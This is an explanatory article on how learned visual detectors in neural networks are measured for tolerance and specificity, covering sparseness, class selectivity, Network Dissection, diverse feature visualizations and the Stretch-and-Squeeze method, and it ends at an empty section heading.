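# Tolerance and specificity in learned visual detectors, and how they fail under distribution shift

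## Learned visual detectors and how they are tested

A visual detector is a part of an image-processing system whose output people interpret as a sign that a picture contains a particular thing, such as a dog, a wheel or a curved edge. Engineers used to write detectors by hand. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its detectors form while it trains on example images, and nobody decides beforehand what most of them will respond to. A good detector has tolerance, which means it responds to its target in many forms, and specificity, which means it does not respond to anything else. Much research on learned vision examines how far one detector can have both, and how each is affected when the pictures change.

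A dog detector might be tested on four photographs: a dog standing side-on, a dog seen from directly above, a wolf, and an empty kennel. The detector gives each photograph a score, and getting a yes or no requires choosing a cut-off above which the score counts as "dog". The side-on dog is a hit if it scores above the cut-off, the dog seen from above is a miss if it scores below, and the wolf or the kennel is a false alarm if it scores above.

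These mistakes probably have different causes. An overhead view hides the legs and the profile of the snout, so a detector that depends on them has too little tolerance. A wolf looks much like a dog, so a false alarm there suggests that the detector's boundary is a little too wide. The kennel contains no animal, so a detector that responds to it may have been responding all along to wire mesh and concrete floors, which happened to surround the dogs in its training pictures. Researchers call such a stand-in for the target a proxy.

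Suppose the scores are 9 for the side-on dog, 4 for the dog from above, 6 for the wolf and 5 for the kennel. A cut-off of 7 gives no false alarms and one miss. A cut-off of 3 gives no misses and two false alarms. No cut-off sorts all four correctly, because the overhead dog scores below both pictures without a dog. Moving the cut-off only swaps one kind of mistake for the other, and removing the mistakes requires a detector that scores the overhead dog above both the wolf and the kennel. For the same reason, a claim that a detector finds 95% of dogs means little without how often it responds when there is no dog.

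### A picture as numbers, a unit as a weighted sum

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Krishna (2026), in an introductory lecture on computer vision, gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture, which takes 1.44 million numbers, and points out that all the pixels change when the camera moves. A dog in the picture is still the same dog, so a detector has to give nearly the same answer for lists of numbers that may have very little in common.

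The simplest way to get from a list of numbers to a score is a weighted sum. Stanford CS231n (2025), Stanford University's computer vision course, writes it as f(x, W) = Wx + b, where x is the list of pixel values, W holds the weights and b is an offset. For one class and a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that is

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{3072}x_{3072} + b$$

A bright pixel raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The weights, laid out as a picture, form a kind of template, and the score measures how well the photograph matches it. Having only one template per class severely limits the classifier. The course lists a class whose members fall into three separate clusters as a hard case for this kind of classifier. Dogs seen from the front, the side and above plausibly form such a class, and a template that averages the three views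 matches none of them well.

Neural networks get past this by stacking layers of units, or artificial neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and then applies a threshold. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe this in *Zoom In* for InceptionV1, an image classifier they studied for thousands of hours. Each unit adds up the weighted outputs of units in the layer before it, then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

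$$a = \max(0, s)$$

The result a is the unit's activation. The offset b sets how much evidence it takes to activate the unit. If b is −5, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 5 for the activation to rise above zero. When researchers write that a unit "fires", they mean that its activation is above zero or, more loosely, that it is high. The threshold set by b is separate from the cut-off in the dog example, which an investigator picks afterwards to turn activations into yes or no.

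A detector can be a single unit, a direction (a weighted combination of the units in a layer), or a feature that an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a layer's activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat all three as functions that turn an input into one number, which is the property that matters for testing.

### Layers, convolution and the receptive field

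The first layer of a network works on pixels, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before, so simple responses can combine into complicated ones. According to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 has a car unit that responds to wheels at the bottom of the image area it covers and car windows at the top. Layers also solve the problem of the single template, because one unit can respond to a dog seen from the side, another to a dog seen from above, and a unit in the next layer can add the two and respond to either.

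Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit applies the same small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, at every position in the picture, producing a map with one activation per position. If a pattern moves in the picture, the response to it moves correspondingly on the map, a property called equivariance. To get one number for a whole picture, researchers often take the highest value on the map, called the peak activation.

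The receptive field of a unit is the part of the picture that can affect its activation. A unit with 5 by 5 weights on the pixels has a field of 25 pixels. Units in a second 5 by 5 layer have fields 9 pixels wide, and those in a third have fields 13 pixels wide. The receptive field limits what a unit can detect. A unit whose field covers a few square centimetres of fur cannot tell a dog from a rug, whatever the pictures that activate it most look like to a person. If the field covers the whole photograph, the unit's activation can depend on the kennel as well as the dog.

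*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses an operation called attention in every layer to combine information from all the patches. Each layer of a convolutional network is built to process neighbouring pixels together, whereas a vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from its training data.

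### Training, and what a held-out test can catch

A new network's weights are random numbers, and training adjusts them using photographs that people have labelled with the name of the thing they show. For each photograph, the network produces a score for every class on a fixed list, and a formula called the loss turns those scores into one number that is small when the right class scores high. Usually the formula converts the scores to probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability for the right class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this with fresh photographs until the loss stops falling.

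The loss depends only on the final answer, so training can reinforce any internal response that lowers it, whether to ears or to fences.

ImageNet is the best-known collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that researchers use most, which comes from an annual competition and has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Because 120 of the classes are dog breeds, training on ImageNet strongly rewards a network for telling a whippet from a greyhound, and Olah and colleagues note that such a network develops many units for dogs and their parts. The organisers found the photographs by typing class names into image search engines, along with variants such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" and translations into other languages, and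 paid online workers to check that each one showed the right object. ImageNet's whippet photographs therefore reflect how people photograph and caption whippets, and probably few were taken from directly above.

A large network can simply memorise its training photographs. To catch this, researchers keep back a held-out test set that plays no part in training, and measure the error on it:

$$L_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{I}[\hat f(x) \neq y]$$

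The test error is the share of pictures x in the test set S for which the network's answer differs from the label y. It also estimates how the network will do on future pictures, provided they come from the same source. ImageNet's organisers gathered the validation and test photographs with the search procedure they had used for the training photographs, then split them at random into the two sets. The test set therefore has the same correlations as the training set. If dogs often appear with kennels in one, they do in the other, and a network that detects kennels will label many dogs correctly in both. A held-out test is very good at showing that a network has memorised its training pictures, but it can't show that the network relies on a proxy found in both sets.

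How narrow the word "same" is became clear when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet. They went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, took photographs that people had uploaded in a similar period, gave workers the original instructions, and ended up with 10,000 new images. Every classifier they tried did worse on them, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. They split the difference between the old error and the new one into three parts:

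$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they are drawn from. The last bracket is random sampling error, which is about one point either way for 10,000 images. The first bracket is the effect of researchers tuning their models on the same old test set for ten years. If that were the main cause, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, because they had more chances to adapt to the test set. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models barely changed. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the distributions, despite the care taken to avoid one. Recht and colleagues could recover almost exactly the old accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so small choices in how people filter photographs seem to change accuracy by ten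 points or more. The classifiers all date from 2018 or earlier, so the figures are not current, but the argument about distributions doesn't depend on them.

A distribution shift occurs when the images a network is used or tested on come from a different source than its training images. The new images might come from another camera or country, be drawings instead of photographs, or show every dog from above because a drone took them. A shift does not always harm performance. If fences disappear from the images, a dog detector that responds to the dogs themselves still works, but one that responds to fences fails.

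### How a unit comes to be called a detector

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined units in a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The labels included airfields, hangars and runways, which do not always contain airplanes, but there was no "airplane" label. Unit 150 nevertheless responded to airplanes. To test this, they ran the network on ImageNet, whose images and classes were not used in training, and counted a peak activation above 23.4 as "airplane". This separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, meaning that the miss rate and false alarm rate averaged 14.4%. The unit presumably formed because detecting airplanes helps the network recognize runways, and so lowers its loss.

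The name "airplane detector" came afterwards, from a matching procedure that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first described in *Network Dissection*. They assembled pictures in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, marked the regions above that level, and compared them with the regions for each concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept, and if several concepts pass, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

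That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size meet it when they share about 8% of their area. This is partly justified because the procedure limits each unit to half a percent of all positions, so a unit can't cover a concept that is common in the pictures. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change how many detectors they find but not the ranking of the networks. They also acknowledge that the method cannot find a concept that is missing from their collection. In the highest convolutional layer they tested, people judged that the automatic labels fitted the strongest image patches for 71% of units, compared with 91% for labels written by humans. In the lowest layer, the automatic labels fitted for only 37% of units.

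Having 1,197 concepts to choose from does not by itself explain why units match them. In the same study, Bau and colleagues replaced the units in one layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information, so the network could classify exactly as well as before. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units match concepts that people have names for far more often than arbitrary combinations do, even though nothing in the training required this.

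It is harder to tell whether a unit's label is right. The most common check is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show what this check misses. In a test of six pictures, a unit that responds to pets is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label for the unit | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Active images that fit the label | IoU |
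|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 33% | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 |

On the active images alone, "animal" fits as well as "pet", because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are not among them. The overlap score counts these misses and picks out the right label, "pet". A sound measure should drop when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both checks on 18 measures, and only five passed, including IoU.

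Top images can also mislead when a unit responds to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no common property behind the three. They call such units polysemantic. Someone who saw only the cat images would have named the unit wrongly. As an example of a clean high-level detector, they give a unit in the same network that they believe responds to dog heads in any pose. Their evidence is a set of photographs that activate the unit strongly and a synthetic picture, which a program makes by adjusting an image until the activation is as high as possible. Unlike a photograph, the synthetic picture contains only what raised the activation, so a kennel should not appear in it merely because kennels tend to surround dogs. They consider the two together already quite a strong argument, and suggest rendering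 a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from many angles as a further test. Of the three methods, only this one would reveal dog heads that the unit fails to respond to.

Neuroscientists met the same problem first, in cells of the monkey's visual cortex, and part of the vocabulary comes from them. Rust and DiCarlo's 2010 study, *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared two stages of the visual cortex and used the terms "receptive field", "tolerance" and "selectivity", which is neuroscientists' word for specificity.

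## Specificity and tolerance, defined and measured

Specificity is how selectively a detector responds to its target rather than to other things, and tolerance is how much the target's appearance can change before the detector stops responding. Measuring either one requires naming the target. People have to infer a learned detector's target from the images that activate it, and they can get it wrong. If they mistake a kennel detector for a dog detector, they will find that it has poor specificity for dogs, even if its specificity for kennels is excellent. Many common measures don't refer to a target, so they are easy to compute but measure something slightly different from specificity.

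### Sparseness

Sparseness measures how few of the pictures in a test set a unit responds to. Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, used it to describe neurons in the monkey visual system, and the formula works just as well for artificial units:

$$S = \frac{1 - \dfrac{\left(\sum_i R_i/n\right)^2}{\sum_i R_i^2/n}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{n}}$$

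Here R_i is the response to picture i and n is the number of pictures. The upper fraction is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses. It equals 1 when every picture gives the same response, which makes S zero, and it shrinks as the response concentrates in fewer pictures. Dividing by 1 − 1/n makes the maximum of S exactly 1.

Suppose a unit's responses to four pictures are 10, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 2.5, its square is 6.25, and the mean of the squares is 25. The fraction is 6.25 / 25 = 0.25, so S = (1 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1. If a second unit's responses to the same pictures are 10, 8, 6 and 4, the mean is 7, its square is 49, the mean of the squares is 54, and S is about 0.12. Both units give their strongest response, 10, to the same picture, so their responses to that picture alone can't distinguish them.

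S depends on the test set as well as the unit. Suppose a perfect dog detector gives 10 for any dog and 0 for anything else. On a set of ten pictures, its S is 1 if one picture shows a dog, 0.56 if five do, and 0.11 if nine do. A constant background response also lowers S. Adding 5 to each of the responses 10, 0, 0, 0 reduces it from 1 to 0.33. The formula also assumes that responses are never negative. That holds for firing rates and for units with a ReLU, but a classifier's output units can be negative, and S can then exceed 1.

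Most importantly, S does not depend on which pictures produce the response. InceptionV1's polysemantic unit for cats and cars would score high on a test set with few cats or cars, though it is specific to neither.

### Class selectivity, monosemanticity and the true-negative rate

Measures of class selectivity bring the target back by using the labels on the pictures. A common one, class-conditional mean activity selectivity, takes the class with the highest average activation and compares that average with the average over all the other classes:

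$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

A unit that responds only to whippets scores 1, and a unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0. But the score can mislead because it uses only averages. Suppose a unit has an activation of 20 on 5 of the 50 whippets in ImageNet's validation set, 20 on 1% of the 49,950 other photographs, and 0 on the rest. The two averages are 2 and 0.2, and the score is 0.82, which looks like a strong preference for whippets. Yet the unit misses 90% of the whippets, and about 500 of the 505 photographs that activate it show something else.

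*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several measures of selectivity on a large set of units in AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012. Class-conditional selectivity gave misleadingly high values, and so did precision, the share of a unit's strongest images that belong to one class. The units that looked most selective had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. The paper concludes that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers.

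That finding can be consistent with the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues described. The unit's miss rate and false-alarm rate averaged 14.4%. If each was 14.4%, then among the 50,000 validation photographs, of which 100 show airplanes, the unit would find about 86 airplanes and raise about 7,200 false alarms. Only one in 85 of the photographs that activated it would contain an airplane. On pictures taken around airports, that share would be much higher. Whether the unit deserves the name "detector" depends on how rare the target is where someone uses it, and neither the label nor the averaged error rate includes that information.

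In medicine, "specificity" means the true-negative rate, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. For a visual detector, the true-negative rate is the share of pictures without the target that score below a cut-off. Specificity in the sense used for detectors applies to the graded response and needs no cut-off. A unit that never fires has a true-negative rate of 100% but isn't specific to anything.

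Monosemanticity is the opposite of the polysemanticity that Olah and colleagues found in the cat-and-car unit. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) describe a monosemantic neuron as one that corresponds to a single coherent concept, and they note that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure monosemanticity in sparse autoencoders. Specificity is a stricter requirement, because a monosemantic unit's concept can be arbitrarily broad. A unit that responds to every animal is monosemantic but is a bad dog detector, because a unit specific to dogs responds only to dogs.

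### Absolute and relative tolerance

To measure tolerance, an investigator changes the target's appearance and records what happens to the response. Zoccolan and colleagues took an object that a neuron responded to strongly and showed it at four sizes. They divided each response by the largest one and averaged the results, leaving out the best size itself:

$$ST = \left\langle \frac{R_{size}}{R_{max}} \right\rangle_{R_{size} < R_{max}}$$

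If a unit's response is 10 at its best size and 6, 3 and 0 at the other three, its index is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.3. An index near 1 means that changing the size hardly alters the response, and 0 means that the unit responds only at its best size. Like sparseness, the index depends on the test. Without the size that gave 0, the same unit would score 0.45, so two tolerance indices are comparable only if they cover the same range of change.

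Clutter, meaning other objects in the picture, needs a different index, because the other objects may activate the unit by themselves. Zoccolan and colleagues subtracted that contribution:

$$CT = \left\langle \frac{R_{both} - R_{other}}{R_{target} - R_{other}} \right\rangle$$

Suppose a unit's response is 10 to the target alone, 2 to another object alone, and 6 to the two together. The index is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5, the value for a unit that averages its responses to the two objects. A unit that responded to the pair as strongly as to the target alone would score 1.

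These indices measure absolute tolerance, which is how much of a unit's response remains after a change. Relative tolerance is how well the unit keeps its order of preference among objects, even if every response falls. Suppose a unit's responses to a dog, a wolf, a chair and a cup are 10, 6, 2 and 2 in large pictures, and 5, 3, 1 and 1 in small ones. Each response halves, so absolute tolerance is 0.5, but the order stays the same, so relative tolerance is complete. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, another study of the monkey visual system, measured relative tolerance as the correlation between the responses to eight shapes at one size and at another, averaged over all pairs of sizes. For the four objects above, that correlation is 1.

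Someone using a single unit with a fixed cut-off needs absolute tolerance. With a cut-off of 7, the unit in the example detects the large dog but misses the small one. A later layer that combines many units needs only relative tolerance, because it can compare one response with another. Zoccolan and colleagues point out that this takes further processing, which seems feasible for position and size. They are less sure about clutter, because there are nearly unlimited ways to clutter a scene.

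Absolute tolerance also limits relative tolerance, because once the response to the preferred object has dropped to the level of the others, there is no order left to preserve. Well before that point, a neuron's random variation can hide the difference. Zoccolan and colleagues therefore divided the difference between the responses to an effective and an ineffective object by the average of their standard deviations. If those responses are 30 and 6 spikes per second with standard deviations of 6, the result is 4. At a size where they are 9 and 6, with the same variation, it is 0.5, and the neuron will often respond more to the ineffective object. Artificial units normally give the same activation every time they process the same picture, so even a tiny difference preserves the order. But a ReLU sets every response below its threshold to exactly zero, which removes any order among those responses.

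### Equivariance and robustness

Equivariance is easy to confuse with tolerance because both are about what happens when the input changes. Write x for a picture, T for a change such as a shift to the left, and f for a network's response. The definitions are:

$$\text{invariance: } f(Tx) = f(x) \qquad \text{equivariance: } f(Tx) = T'f(x)$$

T′ is a corresponding change in the response. If a convolutional layer's map has four positions, its activations might be 0, 0, 9, 0 before the dog moves left and 0, 9, 0, 0 afterward. The map as a whole is equivariant, since the 9 has moved with the dog. The unit at the third position has gone from 9 to 0, so it has no tolerance for this shift. The peak activation is 9 both times, so it is invariant. Taking the peak is one form of pooling, which turns an equivariant map into a tolerant detector. Many convolutional networks skip positions in some layers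 to save computation, so the equation holds exactly only for some shifts. It also does not hold exactly near the edges of the picture.

A convolutional layer is equivariant by design, but only to shifts. Nothing in that design makes the map respond in an orderly way when a dog turns its head.

Robustness usually means that a whole network stays accurate when images are noisy, blurred, or deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Images altered to cause mistakes are called adversarial examples, and the alterations are often too small for people to notice. A network can be robust even if one of its detectors has little tolerance, as long as other detectors compensate. Some authors, however, write "robust" where neuroscientists would write "tolerant".

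### Units that fool a single measure

Two extreme units show why specificity and tolerance have to go together, and why both need the right target. The example uses ten photographs: a dog in a kennel, a dog on a beach, an empty kennel, and seven with neither a dog nor a kennel. Each unit outputs 10 when it responds and 0 when it doesn't.

| Unit | Photographs that activate it | Sparseness | Hit rate for dogs | True-negative rate for dogs |
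|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | all ten | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Dog | two dogs | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| Kennel | dog in kennel, empty kennel | 0.89 | 50% | 88% |

The always-on unit has full tolerance because its response stays the same when the dog is smaller, upside down or hidden behind a sofa. It has no specificity because its response gives no information about the picture. Any tolerance index based only on transformed dogs would give this unit the highest possible score.

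The kennel unit is as sparse as the dog unit. It may also be highly tolerant, if it responds to kennels at any size and from any angle. Only the photographs that separate dogs from kennels, the dog on the beach and the empty kennel, show that it detects kennels instead of dogs.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, dealt with the always-on unit by building a penalty into the score. They were among the first to measure tolerance inside deep networks. For each unit they set a threshold so that it fired for 1% of randomly chosen inputs. They then picked inputs that activated the unit almost maximally, transformed them, and counted how often it still fired. The score is the ratio of the two firing rates:

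$$\text{invariance score} = \frac{\text{share of transformed best inputs that fire the unit}}{\text{share of random inputs that fire the unit}}$$

A unit that fires for every transformed input and for 1% of all inputs scores 1 / 0.01 = 100. A constant unit fires for every input whatever the threshold, so it scores 1 / 1 = 1. Dividing by the overall firing rate gives higher scores to units that fire rarely, which is closer to measuring sparseness than specificity for a particular target. The kennel unit could therefore score 100.

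Goodfellow and colleagues shifted or rotated striped patterns, and compared patches from natural videos at 60 frames per second with the same patches up to five frames earlier or later. The videos contained shifts, rotations in the plane of the picture, and rotations in depth. The best single-layer network scored about 32, so on average its units still fired for roughly a third of the transformed inputs. The networks were small by later standards, and most were trained without labels. The more lasting problem is that the test can reveal only tolerance to transformations chosen in advance.

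### What a preferred stimulus leaves out

To name a unit, researchers usually start with its preferred stimulus, the photograph or synthetic image that activates it most strongly. This image gives a good idea of what the unit is specific to, but it can completely hide the unit's tolerance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain this with two kinds of cell from the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing in mammals.

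David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple and complex cells in cats in the 1960s. A simple cell responds to light and dark stripes of one orientation and width at one position. It behaves much like an artificial unit that computes a weighted sum and then applies a threshold. A complex cell also prefers one orientation and width, but it responds wherever the stripes fall within its receptive field. Vision scientists describe the position of the stripes by their phase, an angle that runs from 0° to 360° as the pattern shifts by one full cycle. If φ is the phase relative to the cell's preferred phase, a simple cell's response is roughly max(0, cos φ).

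The standard model of a complex cell, the energy model, squares and adds the responses of two filters whose phases are 90° apart:

$$\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$$

The sum is the same at every phase, so the model is perfectly tolerant. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a different mechanism, in which a complex cell pools several simple cells that prefer different phases. If the connections vary a little in strength, the tolerance is only approximate. The last row of this table gives made-up but plausible values for such a cell.

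| Phase relative to the best | 0° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex cell, energy model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complex cell, uneven pooling | 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Synthesising the preferred stimulus produces a similar-looking striped patch for the simple cell and the unevenly pooled cell, so the images don't show the most important difference between them. The unevenly pooled cell yields only one patch because its response has a single peak, even though the response never falls below 80% of that peak. Restarting the search from different random images is a common remedy, but it doesn't work well here. When Cadena and colleagues ran six searches on a model of this kind, four ended at the same patch.

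### Searching for images that differ and still activate

Cadena and colleagues instead searched for a whole batch of images at once. Each image has to activate the unit strongly, and the images have to differ from one another. A program starts with n images of random noise and adjusts them to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$L = \lambda\, d_{min} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( y_i + \alpha \log P(x_i) \Big)$$

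Here d_min is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured on the activations of the layer just before the unit. The unit's activation for image i is y_i, and P(x_i) is the probability of that image under a separate model of natural photographs. This term discourages images that look like noise. The constants λ and α weight the distance and the probability.

Maximising the smallest distance between images, rather than the average, keeps the batch varied. For a complex cell, the program could make the average distance large by putting half the images at one phase and half at the opposite phase, but the batch would then show only two phases. Its smallest distance would be zero because it would contain duplicates, so maximising that distance forces the images to spread out evenly.

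A larger λ makes the images more different from each other but eventually lowers the activation they produce. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest for which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. They chose the 90% threshold by looking at the results, and a different threshold would change how tolerant every unit appears. For the model of a complex cell they used 80%, and the batch then covered the full range of phases evenly.

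They applied the method to VGG-19, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. In one of its middle layers, giving up at most 10% of the activation produced images at least twice as different from each other as those from a search without the distance term, and 100 times as different for some units. To test whether this came from training or from the network's architecture, they repeated the search on a copy with random weights. All 256 kinds of unit in the trained layer were more tolerant than units in the random copy. Each network's distances are measured in its own preceding layer, so the comparison is between ratios, not between equivalent images. Still, the consistent gap is good evidence that training produces most of the tolerance.

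The batches also showed that units differ in what they tolerate. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. Its response depended on the spacing and colour of the lines, but not on their position or orientation, or on the colour of the background. Cadena and colleagues call this unit a texture detector. Another unit, which they call a shape detector, responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. It tolerated changes in the circle's size and colour, but not in its position.

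They measured the distinction with two scores. For texture, they optimised an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that every crop from it would activate the unit as strongly as possible. They divided the average activation for the crops by the average for the batch of images found earlier. Texture detectors kept a high activation wherever the crop fell. For shape, they averaged each pair of the six images in the batch, which gave 15 blends, and measured how much activation the blends kept. Blending two circles of slightly different size still gives something like a circle, while blending two grids at different angles destroys both. Across many layers of VGG-19, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

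ResNet-50, another classifier trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy, had almost no texture detectors in the corresponding layers. Two networks with the same training pictures and nearly the same test score can therefore learn different kinds of tolerance. The result also complicates a popular way of making preferred stimuli, which maximises the activation of a whole map instead of one unit. For one shape detector, this method produced a field of slanted edges and lost the circular pattern.

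### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Cadena and colleagues' search needs full access to the network, because the program has to work out how each pixel affects the activation. That is impossible with a living brain and often with a commercial system. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method that needs only the responses, and named it Stretch-and-Squeeze. It starts from a reference image x*, usually the unit's preferred stimulus, and looks for an image x that differs from it as much as possible at a chosen layer κ while the response of the unit u, further along in the network, stays the same. The two quantities to minimise are:

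$$-\lVert a^{\kappa}(x) - a^{\kappa}(x^*) \rVert_2 \quad \text{and} \quad |a_u(x) - a_u(x^*)|$$

Here a^κ is all the activations in layer κ, or the pixels if κ is 0. The first quantity is a negative distance, so minimising it makes the distance large, which is the "stretch". Minimising the second keeps the unit's activation close to its original value, which is the "squeeze". Reversing both signs turns the method into a search for adversarial examples, images that hardly change at layer κ but change the unit's activation as much as possible.

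The search imitates evolution. An image generator, trained beforehand on natural-looking pictures, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. In each round, the program makes 50 images, records the responses, and ranks the images, placing one above another if it is at least as good on both quantities and better on at least one. It builds the next round from the top 30%, for up to 500 rounds. Every candidate comes from the generator, so the search can't find a kind of tolerance that would require an image the generator can't produce.

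Tausani and colleagues tested 77 output units of ResNet-50, each of which corresponds to one ImageNet class, such as "cup". They used a standard version of the network and a robust version trained on adversarial examples. In the robust version, changing the pixels as much as possible produced images further from the reference image than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other, and reduced the units' activation by 34% on average. Rotating, shifting and rescaling the reference image changed the pixels less, but the most extreme of these changes reduced the activation more. The units therefore tolerated other changes better than the preset transformations that researchers usually test.

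A 34% drop is a much looser limit than the 10% that Cadena and colleagues allowed, but most of the images that Tausani and colleagues found still produced activations in the top 0.1% of those for natural images. About 63% of these searches ran out of rounds before meeting the stopping rule, but they still reached 85% of the activation of the best photograph on average. A control experiment supports using both objectives. Holding the activation steady without stretching gave images no further from the reference than the random starting images were, and stretching without holding the activation steady gave images that did not activate the unit.

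In the adversarial searches, by contrast, a change about a quarter as large in pixels reduced the activation by 111%, taking it below zero. The same unit tolerates some enormous changes but reacts strongly to some much smaller ones, so a single tolerance number based on how much the picture changed would mean very little.

What changed in the images depended on the layer where the search did its stretching:

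- At the pixels, mostly brightness and contrast changed, and sometimes size.
- At a middle layer, texture and colour changed.
- At a late layer, the viewpoint changed, or several copies of the object appeared.

These descriptions come from looking at the pictures, so Tausani and colleagues checked them by training a simple classifier to guess the layer from a compressed version of the pixels. It was right more than 80% of the time for the robust network and nearly always for the standard one, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. An output unit therefore tolerates several kinds of change, and comparing images only by their pixels will mostly reveal changes in lighting.

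An image that looks very different but keeps a unit's response might be an unusual cup, which would show tolerance, or not a cup at all, which would show a lack of specificity. The search has the same two objectives in both cases, so the distinction has to come from outside the network. Tausani and colleagues this time started the searches from photographs instead of preferred stimuli, with one image for each photograph, layer and version of the network. They recruited 25 people online and showed each of them 540 images. Each image appeared for a twentieth of a second and was followed by a pattern of noise, and the participants then picked one of 12 categories, including goldfish, candle, minibus and cup.

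People recognised the robust network's images far more often than the standard network's. They recognised the robust network's images best when the search had stretched the pixels, less well when it had stretched the middle layer, and least well when it had stretched the late layer. For the standard network, the late layer gave the most recognisable images, and the other two did not differ significantly. People also recognised the preferred stimuli of the robust network's units about as well as ordinary photographs, but recognised those of the standard network's units poorly. The robust network's late-layer images show that its responses to cups match human perception less closely than its preferred stimuli alone would suggest.

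Tausani and colleagues gave the same 12-way test to other classifiers, six standard and six robust. The table shows how often these classifiers chose the right category. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

| Network that supplied the units | Layer stretched | Standard classifiers | Robust classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pixels | 40% | 22% |
| Standard | middle | 48% | 26% |
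| Standard | late | 78% | 64% |
| Robust | pixels | 84% | 94% |
| Robust | middle | 72% | 86% |
| Robust | late | 72% | 89% |

The standard network's output units respond to pixel-stretched images that most other networks cannot identify as the right object, which suggests poor specificity more than high tolerance. Model metamers, which copy a photograph's activations at one layer as closely as possible, give the opposite ranking of the standard network's layers, with late-layer metamers the least recognisable. The two results are compatible because metamers stay close to the photograph, while Stretch-and-Squeeze moves as far from it as possible. A claim about which layer has humanlike tolerance therefore depends on how far from the reference image the investigator looked.

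The pattern also varies with the network and its training, although two other convolutional networks showed similar trends. When Tausani and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained against a different type of adversarial example, similarly trained classifiers recognised its late-layer images at least as well as its pixel-level ones. In a vision transformer, images from the middle and late layers looked much alike, and both were easier to recognise than pixel-level ones.

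The method also works on hidden units, whose targets nobody knows beforehand. Tausani and colleagues ran it on 50 units in each of two hidden layers, varying the pixels as much as possible. The part of the image that mattered to the unit stayed recognisable across results while the surroundings changed, which makes it easier to see what the unit needs than a single preferred stimulus does. They also tried stretching a layer while reading only 1,000 or 100 of its units, and got similar images. In the middle layer, 1,000 units are about 0.5% of the total. This tested whether the method could work on animals, because an electrode array also records only a small fraction of the cells in a brain area. They had not yet tried it on a living brain.

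## Whether tolerance must be traded for specificity

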